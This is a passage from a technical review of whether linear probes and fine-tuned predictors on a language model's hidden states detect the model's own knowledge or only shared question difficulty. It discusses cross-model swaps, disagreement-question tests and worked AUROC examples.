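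Part of the gap may come from noisy labels. GPT-OSS attempted each problem only five times, so its measured success rate could take just six values and depended partly on chance. But the gap was still more than 0.2 for the Qwen models, which attempted each problem 50 times. Longer reasoning also leaves more of the outcome undecided at the end of the prompt, as with GSM8K.

As GPT-OSS's reasoning increased from low to high, the correlation between human difficulty and the probe's predicted difficulty for the model fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. The model still wrote longer reasoning on problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. The drop in correlation counts against the simplest form of the difficulty view, in which a correctness probe just reads human difficulty. If it did, its predictions would have stayed close to the students' results.

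The results also don't show that correctness probes depend on human difficulty at all, because a hidden state can contain information that a particular probe doesn't use. Students' results are also a poor measure of what is hard for language models in general. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, an earlier paper by Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), includes a more suitable measure for one set of school-level maths problems, with difficulty scores based on language models' success rates. If a probe could predict where one model's results depart from such scores, that would be better evidence that it uses information about that model than a departure from students' results would be.

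### Keeping only the names and nouns

Ashuach and colleagues tested which parts of a question a probe needs. They used software to extract the names and noun phrases from each question and put only these into a sentence of the form "This text discusses X, Y, and Z." They gave this sentence to the target model in place of the question, then trained a probe on the resulting hidden states to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly.

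They measured how much of the original probe's above-chance performance remained:

share recovered = (AUROC with names and nouns − 0.5) / (AUROC with the full question − 0.5)

If the full question gave an AUROC of 0.80 and the stripped version 0.71, the stripped version would keep 0.21/0.30, or 70%, of the full question's margin over chance (0.5). On the factual sets, the share was 54% for Mintaka, 75% for TriviaQA and 74% for HotpotQA. It was 76% on MATH, a set of competition problems where a word like "eigenvalue" indicates the topic and, to some extent, how advanced the problem is. The stripped version scored about 0.49, no better than chance, on GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems where a phrase like "savings account" gives little indication of how hard the calculation is.

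These results fit the difficulty and knowledge views equally well. Names and nouns are enough to identify a question's topic and suggest how obscure it is, so the probe could be responding to difficulty. But the hidden states still came from the target model, so the probe could also be responding to how much that model has stored about each name, as with KEEN.

The results do count against the narrower claim that probes mainly detect whether the model has stored the exact fact a question asks for. "Who directed *Jaws*?" and "Who produced *Jaws*?" would both become "This text discusses *Jaws*", so a probe on the stripped version must give them the same score. That probe still kept more than half of the original performance on every factual set. The remaining performance could come from the specific fact or from clues in the wording that the stripping removed, such as whether the question asks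 for a yes or no answer.

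## Predicting one model's answers from another model's hidden states

A self-probe can draw on both the target model's stored knowledge and features of the question. To separate the two, researchers keep the target model's questions and grades but take the hidden states from a different model. This cross-model probe has no direct access to the target's stored knowledge. If it predicts the target's grades as well as the self-probe does, the self-probe's score is not evidence that the target's hidden states contain information specific to the target.

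### How the swap works

Once researchers have graded the target model's answers, they run the same questions through a second model, save its hidden states, and train a new probe on those states to predict the target's grades. A question the target gets wrong is labeled "wrong" even if the second model knows the answer.

Each source model needs its own probe, because the numbers in two models' hidden states don't mean the same things. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a probe trained on one will run on the other without retraining. On trivia tasks, probes moved to the other model had an average AUROC of 0.48, no better than chance, compared with 0.97 on the model they were trained on. The cross-model average rose to 0.94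 when both models' hidden states were described relative to 300 shared anchor examples, which shows that the second model contained the information in different coordinates.

The difficulty hypothesis implies that any model that represents the question well can serve as the source, and that the best source for one target should be the best for every target. The knowledge hypothesis implies that each target's own hidden states should have an advantage in predicting that target's correctness.

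A comparison in one direction can mislead, because the target may be a better model than the source. Running the swap in both directions and averaging the two self-probe margins helps correct for this. If model A's hidden states give an AUROC 0.02 higher than model B's for any target, and neither model has special information about itself, A's self-probe will beat the probe on B's hidden states by 0.02, and B's self-probe will trail the probe on A's by 0.02. The average margin is then zero. An average above zero suggests that models predict their own correctness better than their general quality would explain, though this is a rough guide because effects on AUROC don't add up exactly.

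### The original experiment

Kadavath and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2022 to check whether P(IK) measured only question difficulty. They used two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training data. Model A was trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and model B was trained on a single copy of that dataset mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text.

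Both models answered TriviaQA questions, giving two sets of graded answers. Kadavath and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on each set, producing four P(IK) predictors. The table shows each predictor's AUROC, with its Brier score in brackets. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

| Starting model | Predicting A's correctness | Predicting B's correctness |
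|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8633 (0.1491) | 0.8460 (0.1582) |
| B | 0.8631 (0.1497) | 0.8717 (0.1443) |

The choice of starting model made almost no difference for A's answers, but starting from B raised the AUROC for B's answers by 0.026. Kadavath and colleagues called the results "mixed but encouraging".

A may have had information about itself despite the tie on its answers. B may be the better predictor in general, since it answered 176 more test questions correctly than A. The average self-prediction margin is 0.013. If each model had an advantage of 0.013 in predicting itself, and B also had a general lead of 0.013, the two would cancel on A's answers and add up to 0.026 on B's, which matches the table. But this is one pair of models, and the AUROCs have no error bars, so chance could also explain the pattern.

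The experiment was also not very sensitive. Both models had trained on the same high-quality dataset, so they probably stored many of the same facts, and they did get many of the same questions right and wrong. Because P(IK) training changes the whole model, fine-tuning B on A's grades can also teach B which topics A is bad at, which would narrow the gap between them.

### Large models that predict each other

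Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran a similar test on two much larger models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They concluded that models have little or no special information about their own correctness.

The questions came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. The target models wrote full responses, and a judge model with access to the right answers graded them. Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned each model to predict the grades. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In the version closest to a pre-generation probe, the predictor received only the question and the target model's name, and predicted "yes" or "no" on whether the target would answer correctly. Its score was the probability it assigned to "yes". Training used about 10,000 graded questions and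 testing about 3,500.

Llama predicted its own correctness on MMLU with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Llama answers 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always guessing "correct" would score about as well as either predictor. The same is true for Qwen, which answers 83.5% correctly. Qwen predicted its own correctness with 83.1% accuracy, and Llama predicted Qwen's with 82.8%. Because no predictor beats a constant guess, the similar accuracies are very weak evidence against self-knowledge.

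AUROC is a better measure here because a constant guess scores only 0.5. Xiao and colleagues also report it for this pair and for two pairs of smaller models.

| Target model | AUROC when predicting itself | AUROC of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.753 (Qwen2.5-72B) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 (Llama3-70B) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.730 | 0.737 (Llama3.1-8B) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.728 | 0.703 (Qwen2.5-7B) |
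| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.719 | 0.751 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.756 | 0.714 (Qwen2.5-7B) |

These scores are all well above chance, so the predictors had learned something that the accuracy figures did not show. In each pair, one model was better at predicting both targets: Qwen2.5-72B in the first, Llama3.1-8B in the second and Qwen3-8B in the third. This fits the difficulty hypothesis, under which a good predictor should be good for any target.

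The better predictor's lead was always larger when it predicted itself, though. Qwen2.5-72B beat Llama3-70B by 0.031 when predicting its own answers but by only 0.006 when predicting Llama's. The average self-prediction margins for the three pairs are about 0.013, 0.009 and 0.005, all positive, as the knowledge hypothesis predicts, but very small. Qwen2.5-7B's prediction of itself appears twice in the table, from two versions of the same experiment, and the scores differ by 0.011. A self-prediction advantage of 0.01 could therefore easily be missed, or appear by accident, in a test like this.

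When the predictor could also see the target's response, Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.788 for Llama itself. Xiao and colleagues attribute Qwen's lead to its greater knowledge of the right answers, which lets it check Llama's work. When they removed the responses to take away that advantage, the lead nearly disappeared.

Their most direct evidence for shared difficulty comes from a predictor trained on the results of eight models. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on Llama3.1-8B's grades predicted Llama's correctness from the question alone with an AUROC of 0.735. Adding seven other models' grades to the training data raised the AUROC to 0.781. The second predictor had about eight times as much training data, but most of it was about models other than Llama, so the other models' results must contain a lot of information about which questions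 Llama will get right. This doesn't rule out additional information that is specific to Llama.

### Linear probes on three models of similar size

Both experiments relied on fine-tuning, which can teach a predictor new skills. Ashuach and colleagues trained only linear probes. They used three chat models of similar size: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each was the target in turn, with the other two as sources. The embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B was also a source, but not a target, since it doesn't answer questions.

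The tests covered 10,000 questions each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MATH, 4,000 from Mintaka and 1,000 from GSM1K. HotpotQA usually comes with documents that contain the answer, but Ashuach and colleagues withheld them so the models had to rely on memory. They limited answers to 32 tokens for factual questions and 2,048 for maths, which was enough for the model to work through the problem.

They averaged the cross-validated AUROC over every fifth layer, so the result doesn't depend on a favourable choice of layer. They then subtracted the best other source's score from the self-probe's score. They repeated the analysis with Qwen-3-32B as an additional target and source to see whether a larger model would change the result.

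The table gives the self-probe advantage on the full test sets, with the larger model included.

| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | GSM1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 | +0.018 | +0.021 | −0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 | −0.014 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.014 | −0.010 | −0.006 | −0.020 |

Only Gemma's self-probe had a clear advantage on factual questions. All three of its factual margins were statistically significant but small. On TriviaQA, for example, its AUROC was about 0.75, compared with 0.73 for the best alternative. For the other targets, another model's hidden states worked about as well as the target's own or slightly better. On GSM1K, every self-probe did worse than the best alternative, and on MATH the two performed about equally.

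Gemma's advantage is also weak evidence that it has information about itself, because a model whose hidden states predict every model well will also predict itself well. In the main comparison of three models, Gemma's hidden states were the best source in seven of the nine combinations of target and factual dataset, though Gemma was the target in only three of them. When Ashuach and colleagues replaced the linear probes with small neural networks, Gemma was the best source in all nine.

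Averaging the margins again for Gemma paired with either Llama or Qwen2.5-7B gives a self-probe margin between 0.004 and 0.010 on the three factual datasets. This is probably an underestimate, because each margin compares the self-probe with the best of several other probes, which wasn't always the one from the other model in the pair. But margins this small could also come from noise, and they are a small part of an AUROC of about 0.75.

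For practical purposes, the full-set results favour the critics. Someone who wants to predict a target model's errors on an ordinary mix of questions can apparently do about as well with the hidden states of another model of similar size, provided they have the target's past grades to train on. It is less clear what the results show about the target's own hidden states.

### Why a stronger source can win

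Ashuach and colleagues give two explanations for Gemma's success. One is that the hidden states contain no useful model-side information, and Gemma represents question difficulty better than the other models do.

The other explanation is that each model's hidden states carry information about its own knowledge, but Gemma's also help predict whether the other models answer correctly. The models' correctness matched on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths questions, so a signal that Gemma has stored a fact is a good guide to whether Llama or Qwen has stored it. The probe doesn't need to separate that signal from general difficulty, because both help it predict the target model's grades.

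A simple example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose two models each answer half of the questions correctly and agree on 80% of them. The source's hidden state shows perfectly whether the source will be right, and contains nothing else of use. When the target is right, the source is right 80% of the time, and when the target is wrong, the source is right 20% of the time. Take a random question that the target answered correctly and another that it answered wrongly:

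- The source's signal is higher for the first question with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.
- The signals tie with probability (0.8 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.32, and each tie counts as half.

The AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. That is higher than the 0.75 of Gemma's real self-probe on TriviaQA, even though the source in the example has no information specific to the target. If the target's hidden state held the same kind of information about itself, but in a form that a linear probe could only partly extract, the self-probe could easily have a lower AUROC than the probe on the source.

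A cross-model win therefore shows that the other source is more useful to a probe overall, but the target's hidden state could still contain information that the source lacks. For the same reason, a self-probe can beat a probe on a weaker source without using any model-side information. The two effects are hard to separate when the models agree on most of the test questions. When Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions where the models disagreed, the self-probes had a small advantage on facts but not on maths.

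### Taking shared difficulty out of the scores

Another way to deal with agreement is to subtract the difficulty that all models share. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, did this for models that answer questions about images. They predicted a model's accuracy on whole categories, such as counting objects or reading charts, rather than on single questions.

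They first measured the sources of variation in accuracy across 27 open models and 11 kinds of visual task. Of this variation, 44% came from some tasks being harder for all models, 36% from some models being better overall, and the remaining 20% from models having different strengths and weaknesses. Information about a particular model's weaknesses can help predict only this last 20%.

For three of the models, Kim and Moon then trained linear probes to predict accuracy. The prompt showed a few example questions of one kind and asked the model how accurate it would be on more questions of that kind. Kim and Moon saved the hidden state at the end of this prompt, before the model tried to answer any of the questions. They trained the probes on some kinds of task and tested them on others.

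They scored the probes with a partial correlation, which correlates a probe's predictions with the model's real accuracy after removing from both whatever the other models' average accuracy can explain. A probe that detects only the difficulty shared across models gets a score of zero. As in the other swap experiments, they also trained probes to predict each model's accuracy from the hidden states of the other two.

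None of the self-probes scored reliably above zero across 31 kinds of task. They did a little better across image conditions, such as blur, lower resolution or a larger number of objects to count. GLM-4.6V-Flash's self-probe scored 0.44 on these conditions, but probes on the other two models' hidden states predicted GLM's accuracy almost as well (0.35 and 0.33). The self-probe's lead was only 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.28.

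Other models' hidden states could predict weaknesses particular to GLM even after the scoring removed shared difficulty, because the cross-model probes learned from GLM's own results. They could use any hidden state that represents how blurred an image is to learn that GLM does unusually badly on blurred images, just as a probe can learn that its target is weak in history. So even with this scoring, a self-probe has to beat cross-model probes trained on the same results.

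This is weaker evidence about factual knowledge than the experiments on trivia. The probes had only about 23 kinds of task or 70 image conditions to learn from at a time, and Kim and Moon caution that the probes may have missed information that was present. Averaging over a category also doesn't show whether a model knows the answer to a particular question. Kim and Moon did find a model-specific signal once the models started answering. The average probability that a model gave to its own answers on five questions of each kind had a partial correlation of 0.26 with its accuracy, compared with −0.01 for other models' answer probabilities.

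## Testing probes on questions where models disagree

Researchers can reduce the effect of agreement between models by scoring the probes only on questions where the models disagree. On these questions, the source model's success no longer indicates that the target model will succeed.

### How agreement hides a model-side signal

In the experiments by Ashuach and colleagues, pairs of models agreed, meaning both were right or both were wrong, on an average of 77% of questions in Mintaka, 80% in TriviaQA and 83% in HotpotQA. On the maths datasets, they agreed on an average of 72% of questions in MATH and 82% in GSM1K.

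Because models agree so often, other models can stand in for the target. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The predictor was how many of two other models gave the same answer as the target. For Llama-3-8B, this predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.813, against 0.759 for the consistency of Llama's own repeated answers. Agreement with the other models was also the better predictor for Mistral-7B (0.820 against 0.699), but not for Phi-3-mini (0.801 against 0.809). This method needs the models' answers, so it isn't a pre-generation probe, but it shows how informative one model's behaviour can be about another's.

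Agreement also dilutes any signal specific to the target. Suppose two models each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly and agree on 80 of them. The AUROC compares each of the target's 50 right answers with each of its 50 wrong ones, which makes 2,500 pairs. Only 10 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones are on disagreement questions, so 100 pairs, or 4%, compare one disagreement question with another. If the self-probe beat a cross-model probe by 0.10 on those pairs and tied with it on the rest, its AUROC on the full set would be only 0.004 higher.

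Testing only on disagreement questions removes this dilution and also makes shared difficulty much less useful. Call the two models A and B. Every disagreement question is one that only A answered correctly or one that only B did. Suppose a score depends only on general difficulty, so each question gets the same score whichever model is the target. When A is the target, the AUROC is the chance that a random A-only question scores above a random B-only question. When B is the target, the right and wrong labels switch places, so

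AUROC for B = 1 − AUROC for A.

The two values for a difficulty score always average exactly 0.5, so if the value for one model is above 0.5, the value for the other is below 0.5 by the same amount.

### The first test, in 2022

Kadavath and colleagues studied P(IK) on questions where two models disagreed, using the same 12-billion-parameter models as in their swap experiment. They trained each model on its own graded answers to estimate P(IK). In the TriviaQA test set, they found 650 questions that only model A answered correctly and 826 that only model B answered correctly.

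| Model making the estimate | Average P(IK) on the 650 A-only questions | Average P(IK) on the 826 B-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model's estimates were higher for the questions it could answer. Shared difficulty can't produce this pattern by itself, because it would raise both models' estimates for the same questions.

The groups differed by 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B, which Kadavath and colleagues describe as "only around 6%". They published no error bars, but the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. A number between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so with groups of this size the standard error of each difference is at most about 0.026, which is less than half of either difference.

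The effect is still small. Even on questions that a model answered correctly and its counterpart didn't, the model's average P(IK) was below one half. In a scatter plot, the individual estimates for the two groups overlap heavily.

The pattern could also arise because the models are better at different topics. B had trained on additional web text, which may have made it better at questions about popular culture, for example. A predictor trained on B's grades could then learn to give all such questions a higher score, without detecting whether B had stored any particular fact. The swap experiment is a better test of this, because both starting models learn from the same grades. Kadavath and colleagues repeated it on the disagreement questions alone. They give no figures, but report results similar to those on the full set, where starting from B helped to predict B's answers but starting from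 A didn't help to predict A's.

### Training on all questions and testing on disagreements

Ashuach and colleagues ran a larger version of this test with linear probes. They trained the self-probe and the cross-model probes on all the training questions, including those where the models agreed, but scored them only on held-out questions where the target and source models had opposite results.

Training the probes on disagreement questions, as well as testing them there, would invalidate the comparison. On those questions, the source model is right exactly when the target model is wrong. Suppose Llama's hidden states showed perfectly whether Llama would be right and contained nothing about Gemma. A probe trained only on their disagreements could learn to reverse Llama's signal, predicting that Gemma will fail whenever Llama will succeed. It would score a perfect 1 without any information about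 Gemma's stored knowledge.

Training on all questions prevents this. Because the models usually agree, the probe learns to associate signs of Llama's success with Gemma's success. On the disagreement questions, Llama is right only when Gemma is wrong, so Llama's information about itself can't help the probe. It can lower the cross-model probe's score, though, which makes any self-probe advantage harder to interpret.

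The table gives the number of disagreement questions for each pair of the three main models.

| Dataset | All questions | Gemma and Llama | Gemma and Qwen2.5 | Llama and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 4,000 | 805 | 973 | 946 |
| TriviaQA | 10,000 | 1,588 | 2,238 | 2,320 |
| HotpotQA | 10,000 | 1,592 | 1,730 | 1,802 |
| MATH | 10,000 | 2,932 | 2,967 | 2,519 |
| GSM1K | 1,000 | 186 | 142 | 216 |

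### A small advantage on factual questions

The self-probe beat the best alternative in all nine main comparisons (three target models on each of three factual datasets), and every difference was statistically significant. The same was true when Ashuach and colleagues replaced the linear probes with small neural networks.

On questions where the models disagree, each target's own hidden states gave the best predictions. On the full test sets, only Gemma's self-probe had a clear advantage, possibly because Gemma's hidden states were better for predicting any model. That explanation fits the disagreement results less well, because Gemma's hidden states should then also have been the best source for predicting Llama and Qwen2.5-7B.

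Ashuach and colleagues then added Qwen-3-32B, a model about four times as large, as both a target and a source. Each cell in the table gives the self-probe advantage on disagreement questions in this version, first averaged over layers and then for the best layer.

| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 / +0.056 | +0.034 / +0.081 | +0.025 / +0.035 |
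| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032 / +0.065 | +0.018 / +0.030 | +0.020 / +0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.016 / +0.033 | +0.015 / +0.039 | +0.015 / +0.031 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.000 / +0.005 | +0.022 / +0.012 | +0.015 / +0.045 |

For the three main models, the layer-averaged advantage ranged from 0.015 to 0.034. Adding Qwen-3-32B did not change any of these nine figures to three decimal places, so the larger model was apparently never the strongest alternative source on factual questions. Gemma's and Qwen2.5-7B's layer-averaged results on Mintaka were no longer statistically significant, probably because the larger analysis involved more comparisons, which required a stricter correction.

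The best-layer results are mostly larger than the averages, reaching 0.081 for Gemma on TriviaQA. Choosing the best of several layers can exaggerate an effect, but Ashuach and colleagues don't seem to have chosen the layers with the largest self-probe advantage. The best-layer figure for Qwen-3-32B on TriviaQA is lower than the average, which would be impossible if they had.

### What "about 5%" means

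Ashuach and colleagues summarise the factual result as an advantage of about 5%. This isn't 0.05 of AUROC. It is the self-probe's advantage as a share of the distance between the best alternative and a perfect score:

share of gap closed = (self-probe AUROC − best alternative's AUROC) / (1 − best alternative's AUROC)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the best alternative had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is 0.50 below a perfect score. The self-probe scored 0.034 higher, closing 6.8% of that gap. Across the nine main comparisons, the self-probe closed about 4.5% of the gap on average, and its average advantage in AUROC was about 0.022.

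The same formula, used in reverse, gives an estimate of the AUROCs, since dividing the advantage by the share gives the size of the gap. By this estimate, the self-probes scored between about 0.50 and 0.57 on the factual disagreement questions. Gemma's self-probe on TriviaQA fell from about 0.75 on the full set to about 0.53. For Llama on TriviaQA and Gemma on HotpotQA, the self-probe scored at about chance and beat the best alternative only because that alternative scored slightly below chance.

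Ashuach and colleagues expected lower scores, because models tend to disagree on questions near the limit of what they can answer, where their results are less stable. This fits the 2022 experiment, in which the P(IK) averages were below one half. But the size of the drop also suggests that the self-probes' good scores on the full sets came mostly from information that also predicts other models' success.

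When a router chooses between two models that cost the same, its choice affects whether the answer is correct only on questions that one model would get right and the other wrong. A self-probe with an AUROC of 0.53 on those questions is a poor guide to which model to use, even if its AUROC on the whole dataset is 0.75.

### No advantage on mathematics

On MATH, the self-probes did slightly worse than the best alternative for all three main models, with differences of −0.010 for Gemma, −0.011 for Llama and −0.004 for Qwen2.5-7B. Using the best layer instead of the average, the differences ranged from −0.007 to +0.011, and none was statistically significant. The disagreement subsets for MATH are larger than those for any factual dataset, so a shortage of questions can't explain the contrast with the factual results.

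The same reverse calculation gives self-probe AUROCs on MATH of roughly 0.66 for Gemma, 0.55 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.38 for Llama. Llama's self-probe therefore tended to score the problems Llama failed higher than those it solved. This happens when a probe relies on difficulty shared between models, because if two models share a difficulty score and it does well for one on the problems where they disagree, it must do badly for the other.

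The GSM1K results are much less precise. In the main comparison, the differences were −0.035 for Gemma, +0.012 for Llama and −0.060 for Qwen2.5-7B. With Qwen-3-32B as an additional source, they fell to −0.133, −0.090 and −0.173. The larger model's hidden states may represent the difficulty of these problems better. But each pair of main models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions, which gives a single AUROC near 0.5 a standard error of at least 0.04 to 0.05. These samples are too small to reliably detect an advantage as small as the factual one, so MATH is the better evidence that there is no advantage on math problems.

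Ashuach and colleagues conclude that success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can represent, and not on what a particular model has stored. The timing of the probe could also explain the result. At the end of the question, a model may already have retrieved a fact, but it hasn't yet made any arithmetic errors in a long calculation. A model-specific signal could appear once the model starts working on the problem.

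Other studies of reasoning also found little model-specific information at the end of the prompt. In the logic-puzzle experiment from *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, the useful signal came from the early reasoning instead. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a similar result for models that had to write a conclusion from a set of premises. Before the answer began, a baseline using four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every hidden-state probe in tests outside the training setting. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that probes could predict a model's own success on maths problems, but they didn't compare these probes with probes on other models' hidden states.

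Before a model starts reasoning, its hidden states may still contain information specific to that model that a linear probe fails to extract. The factual and mathematical tests also differ in more than subject. A factual test that required long reasoning, or a maths test that required only recalling a theorem, would help to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the probe's timing.

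### Where in the network the advantage appears

Averaging over layers hides which layers produce the factual advantage, so Ashuach and colleagues also calculated it separately for every fifth layer and the final one. In the early layers, the self-probe did about as well as the best alternative or slightly worse. Its advantage became reliably positive from about layer 10 to 15, roughly 25% to 40% of the way through the layers they probed, and generally grew towards the final layer. On MATH, the difference stayed close to zero across layers, and on GSM1K it was mostly negative.

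They attribute the factual pattern to memory retrieval. Early layers mainly represent the question's wording and grammar, which are the same for every model. Later layers add what each model has stored about the people and things in the question. If two models have stored different facts, their hidden states should diverge in ways that matter for correctness as retrieval proceeds.

This fits the steps of factual recall that Geva and colleagues found. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that the lower and middle layers often supply factual associations, while the upper layers matter more for arithmetic and multi-step reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues, who wrote the paper, caution that this division is only partial.

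The layer profile makes some other explanations less likely. For instance, if the self-probe's advantage came from how each model splits words into tokens, it should already be visible in the early layers. But the profile doesn't show that retrieval is the cause, because a model's confidence could also develop over the middle and later layers, whether or not it has the right answer. And as the source model retrieves its own facts, its hidden states would increasingly mislead the cross-model probe on disagreement questions, which would widen the gap over the same layers.

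Ashuach and colleagues suggest testing their explanation with activation steering, which Ferrando and colleagues used with their "known" and "unknown" directions. If the direction that predicts correctness is part of factual retrieval, moving the hidden state along it should change how often the model answers correctly. But the result could be hard to interpret. A direction might reflect successful retrieval without helping to cause it, so steering would have no effect even if the retrieval explanation were right. Steering could also make a model answer more often without improving its recall, as when steering along the "known" direction caused a model to invent facts.

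A more specific test would interfere with retrieval by blocking attention from the end of the question to the subject's name, as Geva and colleagues did. Researchers could then retrain the probes and repeat the comparison. If the retrieval explanation is right, the self-probe's advantage should shrink along with the model's ability to recall the fact. The most direct test would change which facts the model has stored.

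### Larger models and later evidence

No other group appears to have repeated the disagreement test with hidden-state probes, so the factual result comes from one set of experiments with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. For the largest model, Qwen-3-32B, the self-probe had a significant advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA when averaged over layers, but not on Mintaka. Ashuach and colleagues write that the TriviaQA and HotpotQA results were also significant at the best layer, but their table marks only HotpotQA as significant. One larger model is not enough to show whether the advantage changes with size.

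The closest later evidence from much larger models comes from a different kind of predictor. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called XConf on four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. XConf records a model's past tasks, its confidence on each, and whether it succeeded. After the model completes a new task and gives its confidence, XConf finds the 50 past cases most similar in both task and confidence, and calculates the model's success rate on them. It also shows the model past cases and asks it to reconsider its confidence, then averages the success rate with the revised confidence.

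When Zhang and colleagues replaced a target model's record with another model's on the same tasks, the AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.06 on five of six datasets. The substitute records worked worst where the two models' errors differed. Like cross-model probes, they reflected which tasks were generally hard but not all of the target model's particular weaknesses.

They also controlled for difficulty without limiting the test to disagreements. They counted how many of the other three models answered each question correctly, then compared a target model's right and wrong answers only between questions with the same count. XConf still averaged an AUROC of 0.79 and beat chance in 35 of 36 model-dataset combinations. This control is coarse, because two questions that all three other models answered correctly can still differ in difficulty.

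These results suggest that large models also have patterns of success and failure that shared difficulty doesn't explain, including on reasoning and coding tasks. But XConf uses the model's confidence after it has finished the task, so the results don't show that the information was present before the model started to answer.

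## What a result on disagreement questions can and cannot show

Ashuach and colleagues treat the self-probe's advantage on factual disagreement questions as evidence that the target model's hidden states hold information other models lack. This assumes that on these questions a cross-model probe merely stops benefiting from signs of the source model's own success. But those signs can also mislead the probe, which makes the self-probe look better by comparison.

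### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration, not data. Models A and B answer the same 500 easy and 500 hard questions. Each gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. Within each group their results are independent, so B's success on an easy question says nothing about A's. The models agree on 820 of the 1,000 questions, which is close to the agreement rates on real factual datasets. The other 180 divide evenly:

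| | Only A is right | Only B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 45 | 45 |
| Hard | 45 | 45 |

Suppose A is the target and a score depends only on difficulty, with 1 for every easy question and 0 for every hard one. Of A's 500 right answers, 450 are on easy questions, compared with 50 of its 500 wrong answers. A random right answer outscores a random wrong one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and ties with probability 0.18. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.90. On the disagreement questions, the AUROC is 0.50 because half of the questions in each column are easy.

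A score that is 1 when B answers correctly and 0 otherwise predicts A's correctness with an AUROC of 0.82, because B is right on 410 of the 500 questions that A gets right and on 90 of the 500 that A gets wrong. On the disagreement questions, B is right exactly when A is wrong, so the score ranks every question A gets wrong above every question A gets right, and the AUROC is 0.

A real probe would probably mix the two kinds of information. The last two rows of this table are for scores that rank every easy question above every hard one, then order the questions within each group by one model's correctness.

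| Score | AUROC for A, all questions | AUROC for A, disagreement questions |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty only | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| B's correctness only | 0.82 | 0 |
| Difficulty, then B's correctness | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Difficulty, then A's correctness | 0.99 | 0.75 |

### A gap that comes from the other model

Suppose A's self-probe ranks questions only by difficulty, while the cross-model probe on B's hidden states ranks them by difficulty and then by B's correctness. Both have an AUROC of 0.90 on the full set. On the disagreement questions, the self-probe scores 0.50 and the cross-model probe 0.25. The self-probe thus has no advantage on the full set and a clear one on disagreements, which is the pattern Ashuach and colleagues found for most of their factual comparisons. But in this example the self-probe contains no information about what A has stored.

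Training could easily produce a cross-model probe like this. Unless B's hidden states show difficulty perfectly, signs that B will succeed are extra evidence that a question is easy, so a probe trained on A's grades across all questions will give them positive weight. On the disagreement questions, where A fails whenever B succeeds, that weight pushes the probe's predictions in the wrong direction.

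It helps to split the advantage into two parts:

self-probe advantage = (self-probe AUROC − 0.5) + (0.5 − cross-model AUROC)

Only the first part comes from the target's hidden states. The second part can still be informative, because B's hidden states must contain a signal for it to mislead a probe. A cross-model score well below 0.5 may therefore be evidence of model-side information in B rather than A. Researchers should report the self-probe's distance from 0.5, with a confidence interval, as well as the gap.

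Calculating from the published gaps gives an average score of about 0.54 for the self-probes in the nine main factual comparisons and about 0.52 for the best alternatives. The alternatives were not generally below chance, so misleading signals are unlikely to explain the whole result. They could still explain some of it, since a probe that scores 0.52 might have scored 0.54 without them.

### When one model is better than the other

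The difficulty score's AUROC was exactly 0.50 because A and B were equally good. Now suppose A gets 95% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones right, while B stays at 90% and 10%. On average, only A is right on 47.5 easy and 180 hard questions, and only B is right on 22.5 easy and 30 hard ones. Easy questions make up 21% of the questions only A gets right and 43% of those only B gets right. As a result, the difficulty score's AUROC for A is about 0.39 on the disagreement questions, compared with 0.81 on the full set.

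With B as the target, the same score has an AUROC of 0.61. A self-probe for B could reach 0.61 using only question difficulty, and a self-probe for A could contain information about A and still score below 0.5.

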